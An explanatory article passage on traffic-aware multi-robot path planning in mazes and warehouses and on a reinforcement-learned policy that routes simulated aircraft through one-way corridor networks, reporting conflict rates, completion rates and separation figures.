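|---|---|---|---|
| Game map with rooms (den312d) | 23.5 | 10.5 | −55% |
| Open grid | 10.7 | 6.8 | −36% |
| Maze with wider corridors | 5.8 | 4.8 | −18% |
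| Maze with narrower corridors | 9.0 | 8.6 | −5% |

In mazes, a robot usually has no other route, so knowing the traffic doesn't help much. In the warehouse, when the outsiders kept to one-way aisles, the planner learned the pattern and conflicts fell clearly. When they used the aisles both ways, the method did not reduce conflicts at all, because with equal traffic in both directions, a robot goes against half the flow whichever way it drives.

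Throughput barely changed in most tests, but planning took longer. On one large map, each round of planning took 5.3 seconds instead of 0.6. The throughput figures don't include the delays that real conflicts would cause, which Heuer and colleagues leave to future work, so fewer conflicts might raise throughput in practice.

### Learned traffic in air corridors

One-way corridors also make the task easier for learned policies. In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy with five simulated aircraft in a single corridor, then used it without retraining for up to 40 aircraft in a network of 18 one-way corridors. Each aircraft observes its two nearest neighbours and its next corridor, and no central controller assigns times.

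Head-on meetings don't occur in such a network, so the merges are the difficult places. The aircraft can't stop there because their minimum speed is 60 knots (111 kilometres per hour), so they slow down or fly a longer curve between corridors.

With 40 aircraft, 97% completed their routes in time. At the busiest moment, about 14 aircraft per minute left the network, compared with a theoretical bound of 15. That bound assumes every aircraft flies its route at full speed, so it depends on how quickly aircraft enter, not on how many the corridors could carry. At 90 metres per second and the minimum separation of 150 metres, a single exit could in principle pass 36 aircraft per minute. The policy therefore caused little delay at this level of traffic, but this result does not show how it would perform near full capacity.

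Two merges in a row were harder. In a smaller network of this kind, only 88% of 40 aircraft finished in time. Aircraft were too close to another for 5.8% of the time they spent crossing a corridor, compared with 3.3% in the large network. The reward discourages this but can't rule it out, so Aloor and colleagues propose a separate safety system that takes over when two aircraft get too close.
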